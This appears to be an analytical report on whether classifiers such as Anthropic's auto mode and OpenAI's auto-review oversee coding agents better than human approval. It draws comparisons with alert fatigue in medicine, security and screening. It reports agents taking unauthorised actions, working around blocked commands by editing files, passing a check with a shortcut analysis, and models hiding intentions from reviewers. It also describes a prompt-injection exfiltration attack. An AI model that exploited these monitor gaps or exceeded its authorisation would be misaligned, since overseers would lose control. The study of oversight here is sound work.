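In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative to the prompts. Auto mode is the combination of fixed rules and a classifier in the example of the deleted branches. It also sets aside allow-rules broad enough to permit almost anything, so a user who had such a rule gains a check where there had been none.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present. Only blocked actions count towards these limits, so a dangerous action that the classifier allows does not bring the user back. If an agent attempts three dangerous commands in a row and the classifier has an independent 89 percent chance of blocking each, it blocks all three about 70 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent, at least one command runs. Real attempts at the same goal are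 probably not independent, since a classifier that catches the first is likely to catch the others.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and team plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records a later version that made it the default on every plan.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real dangerous actions, with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. The real actions came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they lean towards dangers people can notice.

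In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without intending it to overwrite the code's shared history. Because users know what they meant, they should in principle be good at catching the actions this classifier misses, provided they see them and pay attention.

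OpenAI's auto-review for Codex checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the limits on the agent stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval, Trębacz and colleagues report. In synthetic tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a dangerous request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They also didn't measure how many of the same dangerous requests a human user would have rejected.

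### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic made that comparison with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being observed, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, and Anthropic checked whether auto mode would have blocked it.

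The testers rejected 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937. Both caught the same 137 commands, the classifier alone caught another 800, and the testers alone caught 6.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 percent of the commands, the classifier caught 89.0 percent, and together they caught 89.6 percent. In auto mode, the user normally wouldn't see the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. A person who also reviewed those commands, as carefully as these testers did, would have stopped six more.

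People caught 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 6 of the 116 it missed, or 5.2 percent. Because the count is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The correlation between their misses is only about 0.09, but when people catch so few commands, even a weak correlation removes more than half of the catches they would have added.

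The testers also did worse as the prompts accumulated. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan's fatigue curve lacked this kind of measurement, and the results contradict its error-free start, because the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue within the session can explain the fall of 12 percentage points, but not most of the misses. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving everything.

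Even the fall may have another explanation. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

### How far the result carries

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it and no project of their own to judge the agent's actions against. Not having a project matters most when the classifier misreads what the user wanted, which is its typical error. The six extra catches may therefore understate what an attentive owner would add. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

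People can do much better than 13.6 percent. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the unrequested ones. But unrequested actions made up seven of their 18 decisions, and each prompt had a plain-language description of what would happen, including any sum of money or recipient. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones, so neither figure is a general rate for human review.

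Still, the gap in the tester study is wide. Even if users working in their own code were four times as good as the testers, they would catch 54 percent, far below the classifier's 89 percent. If both figures held in ordinary use, switching to the classifier would be a large gain even if users stopped checking.

The classifier's 89 percent figure is less certain than it looks, however, partly because Anthropic both sells the product and ran the study. A company devising dangerous commands may favour the kinds its classifier was built to catch, even unintentionally. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If many of them saw the same one, the figure is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate cases.

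The day after the announcement in August 2026, the developer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never going to make them safe. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11 percent and asked for more independent confirmation. No independent team appears to have repeated the tester study.

### Harder tests for the classifier

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April on 128 server-administration tasks. In each task, the user's goal was clear, but the instructions left open how much the agent could affect or how risky the action was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81 percent of those that exceeded the user's authorisation.

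Part of the problem was that 36.8 percent of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project folder, which the fixed rules allow. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. But among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier also missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the authorised ones.

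Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult, and they attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17 percent to a difference in workload. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since April. It worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, which makes it less likely that the classifier had merely learned to recognise particular examples.

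| Test | Who ran it | Share of dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from employees' sessions | Anthropic | 83% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 94% |
| Commands from the tester study | Anthropic and a vendor | 89% |
| Synthetic attacks, after strengthening | Apollo Research with Anthropic | 93% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier saw | Ji and colleagues | 30% |
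| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 19% |

A user approving actions by hand would also have to beat the share in the last column to do better than auto mode. Almost no one would do that on clearly dangerous commands. But a user who caught a fifth of the unauthorised actions on the ambiguous tasks would have done slightly better than auto mode did in April, and manual approval would also have prompted them about the file edits. Nobody appears to have given Ji's tasks to people. The testers' 13.6 percent suggests that people might fail on them too, but a user who knows which files they wanted cleaned up has information that neither the testers nor the classifier had.

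Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file that it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. We can learn little about the classifier from this, because only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against the latest Claude models with the additional safeguards off. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about the effect of added layers. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83 percent with auto-review, although the sandbox may account for some of the difference. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review soon afterwards.

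Willison described an attack that he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop. A code package could come with instructions to download model files before running its tests, using a tool that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Harm in real sessions

The tester study measures detection. To better estimate expected damage, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 means harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual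 approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users had chosen which mode to work in, and some choose manual approval when the stakes are high. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to work on live infrastructure, where each command could do serious damage. Anthropic also recommends manual approval for such work. Manual sessions may therefore have contained more serious harm because they offered more opportunities for it.

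The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode despite the lower percentage. Auto-mode sessions probably run longer, which gives each one more chances to be flagged. But if they do, their rate of harm per action is also lower than the rate per session suggests. The production data are consistent with the tester study but add little independent support.

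### What people look at once the classifier is on

Nobody has measured how carefully people read after switching to auto mode. The testers judged prompts without a classifier to rely on, so we can use their 5.2 percent to estimate how much people would catch behind the classifier only if its presence doesn't change their behaviour.

In Yan's experiment, people blocked nearly as many unrequested actions when a model handled some of the approvals, but the model had sent every unrequested action to them. The experiment therefore tested how carefully people review the actions a monitor sends them, but not whether they would notice anything the monitor had let through.

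A third group in the same experiment had set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 81 percent of the time they chose "ask". When the software then prompted them about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for people who had no rules and reviewed every action by hand. Setting rules may have reassured them. The two groups aren't fully comparable, though, because this group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask", and Yan recruited some of its members later than the others.

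Developers say they relax when something else protects them. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 55.1 percent said the same when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests inside a controlled environment. This may be reasonable, because a mistake in a sandbox usually does less harm.

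In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) examined whether developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with closer review or other safeguards. They surveyed 203 developers about 11 kinds of work, such as planning and testing, and seven kinds of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. In 48 of the 77 combinations of work and action, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. They were no more likely to use other safeguards.

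Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. An agent could read a password file along the way and leave no trace in the final code, so reviewing the code wouldn't reveal it. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70 percent) than those who hadn't (43 percent). That could be because heavy users hear about more incidents, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

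These are correlations between self-reports. Someone who trusts agents may both grant autonomy and skip the prompts, without the first causing the second. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users more often approved actions automatically and more often interrupted the agent. This suggests that some people watch the agent instead of approving each action, rather than stopping oversight altogether.

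Agents are harder to watch when they run for longer and several run at once. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. One agent ran from ten at night until five in the morning. A person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect what it had built. These users are deliberately using the time that the classifier saves, but a dangerous action that gets past the classifier may go unnoticed for hours.

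It also raises the possibility of risk compensation. In the tester study, people missed 86.4 percent of dangerous actions and the classifier missed 11 percent, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than under human review. Anthropic says that auto-mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25 percent more code changes. That increase is far smaller, but it doesn't count the dangerous actions an agent might attempt in a seven-hour run that nobody would have started before.

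### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

The concern so far has been attention, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a broader claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent's user must both get the work done and check how the agent does it, while receiving more information than anyone can follow. Approving one routine request after another encourages quick, automatic judgements. Meanwhile, as Bainbridge argued about factory operators, people who no longer do the work themselves lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake.

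Approval prompts can create a feedback loop if a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains an agent on them. The agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people approve easily, which would make careless approval still more likely. The same could happen with an automated reviewer, since an agent trained on its decisions might learn what it lets through.

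Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility and present no new measurements. Their evidence comes from earlier research on automation, developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review, and studies of other tasks. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Studies of doctors have measured loss of skill more directly, but doctors' work differs from supervising an agent's commands.

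They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas overseeing an agent means keeping track of a whole plan while the agent carries it out. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. The experienced users who interrupt their agents more often may be adapting.

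If the claim is right, replacing approval prompts with a classifier solves only part of the problem. It spares people the repetitive requests that wear down their attention, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automatic checks for properties that don't require human judgement. But it gives people no practice at the underlying work. The tester study compared early and late prompts within a session, so it couldn't detect a loss of skill over months.

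*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes observations from a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. Passi is an author of both works, so they aren't independent endorsements of the argument.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speeds, then average those across the group. Its results fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers at first believed it had succeeded. When they read through its steps, they found it had used a single fly to represent all the others. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

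The lead researcher also described an error that would be even easier to miss. Two common programming languages number video frames differently, one starting from zero and the other from one. An agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the resulting graph will still look plausible.

Passi and Singh observed that supervising agents takes expertise and time, even for specialists whose job is to evaluate them. They also argue that companies hold users responsible for failures without giving them the information or authority to prevent those failures. That may well be true, but their study took place in a laboratory where people study agents for a living, and one would not see it happen there. The study also did not follow anyone long enough to find out whether using agents had made that person worse at overseeing them.

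Human oversight worked in the fruit-fly case. An automatic check of the results had passed the agent's work, and people found the fault because they had time to read the record of what the agent did. Auto mode could free programmers to do more of this, since they would no longer be busy approving routine commands. Few seem to do it now, as only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

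## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security teams

Doctors were dismissing automated warnings long before programmers had to approve AI agents' commands. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, nurses respond to alarms from bedside monitors, and security teams review alerts about possible break-ins on company networks. People in all these jobs report alert fatigue, meaning they pay less attention to alerts as the number of alerts, or the share of false ones, grows. Records from hospitals and security teams cover years of ordinary work with real consequences, which laboratory experiments can't reproduce.

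### What an override means

When prescribing software flags an order, the doctor can change the order or override the alert, usually by giving a reason. In the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. Common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

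A doctor who overrides an alert may still have paid attention to it. For example, a doctor warned that a drug may harm the kidneys can prescribe it anyway and deal with the risk by arranging blood tests. When pharmacists and doctors checked overrides against patients' records and published guidelines, they judged 29.4 to 100 percent of them appropriate, depending on the study.

But a high share of appropriate overrides doesn't prove that doctors were paying attention either, because most alerts may need no action. The relevant measure for oversight is the share of justified alerts that doctors acted on. Four of the studies in the review give enough detail to calculate an upper limit on this share, if we assume every alert the doctors accepted was justified.

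| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Justified alerts acted on, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | 81.9% | 96.5% | 86% |
| Drug interactions | 60.0% | 68.2% | 68% |
| Doses in intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | 40% |
| Kidney function | 78.2% | 29.4% | 28% |

In intensive care, nearly nine in ten overrides were appropriate, but doctors acted on at most 40 percent of justified alerts. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right at least 83 percent of the time. The drug-interaction figures come from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which sampled overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so other prescribers may have done better.

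*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes another hospital, where pharmacists provided a second opinion. Prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, and pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed. Either most of the alerts were irrelevant or the pharmacists had become used to them too. The first explanation seems more likely, since half of the alerts concerned the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner.

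### Too much work or too many repeats

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations of why clinicians override so many alerts. Clinicians might be overloaded, either by their work in general or by alerts that contain no new information, or they might become desensitised, responding less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The study used records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York, who received 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

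Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled had no measurable effect on acceptance.

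The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30 percent, the clinician acts on about 8 percent fewer reminders in total, although a small increase is also within the statistical uncertainty. Clinicians may have time for only a certain number of extra tasks in a visit, so that additional reminders mostly displace one another.

Most of the association between repeats and lower acceptance could come from clinicians ignoring the repeats themselves. If they ignored every repeat and treated all other reminders as before, a five-point increase in the share of repeats would lower the overall acceptance rate by about 7 percent. The association therefore doesn't show that repeats make clinicians less attentive to new reminders, which is the effect that would matter most in a monitoring stack.

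Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and the paper cites another study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

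Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of public health messages sent by email, fax or text message, in which the odds of remembering a message's content were 41 percent lower for each additional message per week. Neither this association nor the comparisons between clinicians can show that more alerts make people pay less attention, because those who receive more alerts may differ in other ways.

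### Alarms at the bedside

An adult in intensive care sets off about 820 alarms a day, and more than 80 percent of them need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. To see how nurses respond, researchers at a children's hospital filmed 40 patients' rooms for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. Only 12.9 percent of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1.0 percent on an ordinary ward, needed action. These figures include alarms that staff wrongly ignored, so inattention alone doesn't explain why they are so low.

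They then timed how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when nobody was in the room. The table gives the response times from their statistical model.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

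After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses on the ward answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest needless alarms, but took almost an hour or longer to answer the slowest quarter. The model does not show this pattern. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were, and a nurse busy with a difficult patient next door would also respond slowly, even without alarm fatigue.

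A larger study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), weakened the case for short-term fatigue. It again found that fewer than 1 percent of alarms needed action and that nurses typically took more than ten minutes to respond. But they reached patients with a potentially lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, so they had evidently learned which alarms were urgent. They also took 15 percent longer to respond with each hour of their shift, and Bonafide suggested that long-term exposure to needless alarms might matter more than exposure in the past few hours.

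### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

All of these studies measure what people do when an alarm sounds. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm that sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when the alarm is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Misses tend to reduce reliance, because people who know that the alarm can fail check for themselves. People therefore check least when an alarm that rarely misses anything is silent.

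Lowering a monitor's threshold can therefore make reviewers take alerts less seriously and look less carefully at everything else. Suppose a company's monitor flags 70 percent of harmful actions, and people act on 90 percent of those flags and catch 40 percent of the harmful actions it misses. Total oversight is 75 percent. The company then lowers the threshold until the monitor flags 90 percent of harmful actions. If people now act on only 70 percent of those flags and catch 20 percent of the harmful actions it misses, total oversight falls to 65 percent.

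Hospital staff can also stop relying on alerts. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the record system gave no effective alerts, so staff didn't rely on them and felt no fatigue. A company whose reviewers report little fatigue in surveys should therefore check that they haven't stopped relying on the monitor.

### Air traffic controllers

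Air traffic control software sounds a conflict alert when two aircraft may be about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 such alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there didn't lose safe separation more often.

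The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic themselves, so an alert usually concerns something they can see and may already be handling. The filmed nurses were outside the room, and most alarms sent their phones a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor". The controllers' alerts were also true much more often, about half the time. The study is good evidence that frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore real ones, but someone reading agent alerts, of which perhaps one in a thousand is real, is more like the nurses.

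Other air traffic records are less useful for testing the effect. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in en route control were nuisances. But they based this estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers ignored alerts that mattered. In a West African airspace, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*. The records included only two true alerts in 11 months, too few to show whether controllers had stopped responding to real ones.

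### Security teams

Security analysts work in security operations centres, where software collects alerts from across a network. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*, whose title comes from a lead analyst's description of the alarms. But most of these alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect but the activity is legitimate. One client sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The team couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack would look the same.

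Coding agents will produce many benign triggers too, because even a very capable monitor can't distinguish a requested deletion from a mistaken one without information about what the user wanted.

Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. New detection software raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore escalated it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. They may have been sceptical of the software's alarms, though nobody has established this. Target's security staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malicious file automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because teams that see many false alarms don't trust the software to act alone. Some hospitals have likewise disabled the alarms on wearable monitors to spare their nurses, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring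 of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*. False alarms can therefore reduce total oversight by leading organisations to switch off automated safeguards, as well as by reducing reviewers' attention.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day from network monitoring alone, although an automatic system handled some of them from 2020. Benign triggers made up 49 percent of the alerts, and at least another 27 percent came from attacks that failed. Only 0.01 percent were associated with successful attacks.

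The job is less hopeless than that last figure suggests, because a single attack can set off many alerts. The figure still amounts to more than 11,000 alerts, from at most 11 attacks. One intruder in 2021 set off about 1,100, most of them by trying to log in to other organisations' computers. An analyst who noticed just one of these could have caught the intruder, though almost all of them came after the break-in. The share of alerts that people ignore is therefore a poor guide to the share of attacks they miss.

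The same records show the danger of treating a lack of alerts as a sign of safety. The team could not have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks from the network alerts, however carefully it had read them.

### Cutting the number of alerts

If needless alerts cause fatigue, removing them should help, but a lower override rate afterward doesn't show that it did. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. The rate would have fallen by the same amount with no change in attention if half of the alerts had been irrelevant and pharmacists had overridden all of those. To show that attention improved, the hospital would have to compare how pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

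Training gave a clearer, though modest, improvement. After intensive care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share of alarms they responded to effectively rose from 38.9 to 46.9 percent, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have contributed to the improvement.

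Security teams have tried ranking alerts by risk, for example by giving a higher score to a computer that triggers several different rules within a short time. Some reported successes such as an 80 percent reduction in alerts, but the evidence was anecdotal until *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on eight sets of alerts. With risk-based ranking, a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92 percent of the time on average, compared with 72 percent when alerts were ranked by the severity level of the rule that fired. No analysts took part, so the test shows that better ranking could save analysts time, but not that they would use it to look more carefully.

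The strongest field evidence on AI triage comes from the security company Sophos. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts they would probably dismiss. Over six months, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 percent of them. Sophos also had analysts review a sample of the alerts the system would have closed, drawn from every category of alert. From their decisions, Sophos estimated a miss rate of 1.36 percent, or less than one wrongly closed alert per client per week. For all but two of the wrongly closed alerts, the same security event had produced other alerts that the system passed on to analysts.

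Both exceptions arose because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Any monitor that learns from its reviewers has this weakness. If tired analysts habitually dismiss a certain kind of alert, the system learns to close it, and neither layer catches real threats of that kind. The sample may not expose the problem, because analysts with the same habit judge the sampled alerts. The study shows that analysts' workload fell, but it doesn't report whether they became more accurate on the remaining 39 percent.

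Language models can investigate alerts that don't resemble past ones. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several on 135 alerts, and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, recognised nearly all of the 80 false ones. But even a perfect score on 80 alerts would be consistent with a false alarm rate of 3 or 4 percent, which could mean thousands of false alarms on a busy day at the supercomputing centre. Real attacks also made up 41 percent of the test, a far larger share than in a security team's queue.

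Analysts are an imperfect standard too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 employees of a working security centre real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83 percent of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. They may have been drawing on experience that is hard to put into words, or guessing from what such alarms usually turn out to be. Such guesses would fail on an unusual attack, which is when a company most needs a person.

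So far, many analysts seem to use language models as reference tools and make decisions themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study in which 45 analysts made 3,090 queries over ten months, or about seven each per month. At that rate, the model is unlikely to have changed how carefully they read most alerts.

### The missing comparison

Few of these studies include people working without alerts. The New York clinicians and the filmed nurses had alerts throughout, so we can use their records to compare more alerts with fewer, but not with none. Software can still prevent harm when doctors override 90 percent of its warnings, if some of the other 10 percent catch mistakes the doctors would otherwise have made. Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research in which prescribing alerts reduced medication errors despite the overrides.

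Records of harm also don't show whether alert software made doctors less careful. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects. Ignoring a justified alert is evidently dangerous, but to isolate the software's effect, we would need to know how often doctors made the same mistakes without it.

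In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups and had each analyst sort 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group received the emails in random order with no AI help. The second received them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts, but didn't know this. The third received them in the same order as the second and also saw the verdicts with brief reasons. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the AI-based ordering, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of seeing the verdicts and reasons.

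The analysts who saw the verdicts also reviewed the emails that the agent had judged harmless. In the commercial product, the agent closes those emails before any analyst sees them. The trial can therefore measure how analysts respond to the agent's mistakes. But in ordinary use, nobody would review a malicious email that the agent had judged harmless unless the company checked a sample of the closed emails, as Sophos does.

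## Cancer screening: AI readers judged by outcomes

Cancer screening is the best-measured case of people and machines checking the same material. Doctors examine large numbers of apparently healthy people, and many of the cancers they miss later cause symptoms and are recorded in a registry. Researchers can therefore count missed cancers as well as detected ones, and they have compared doctors who had a machine's help with doctors who didn't.

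Doctors call the detection rate sensitivity. Specificity is the share of healthy people a test correctly clears, so a specificity of 90 percent means a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) for a radiologist to consider. American regulators approved it in 1998 after it did well in tests on collections of images. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74 percent of American mammograms in 2008.

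Evidence that CAD wasn't helping appeared during this expansion. In 2007, researchers published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. They used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
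| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, so the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. The increases in recalls and biopsies were too large to be due to chance. Across all 43 facilities, overall accuracy was lower with CAD after adjustment for differences between patients and between radiologists.

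In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) to 129,807 read without it. CAD made no real difference to sensitivity (85.3 percent with it, 87.3 percent without) or specificity (91.6 percent with it, 91.4 percent without). But among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. A commentary in The Hospitalist, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, called for Medicare to stop paying for it.

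An older experiment helps explain why software that did well by itself failed to improve radiologists' performance. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 old cases, 31 of them from women who had developed cancer before their next screening. By itself, computer-aided detection (CAD) marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers classed as overlooked, but it also marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases. In the American data from 1998 to 2002, about 5.5 mammograms in 1,000 came from women with cancer. At that rate, even if CAD marked every cancer, only about 1 in 150 marked mammograms would come from a woman with cancer. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly all the marks, and probably dismissed some correct ones too.

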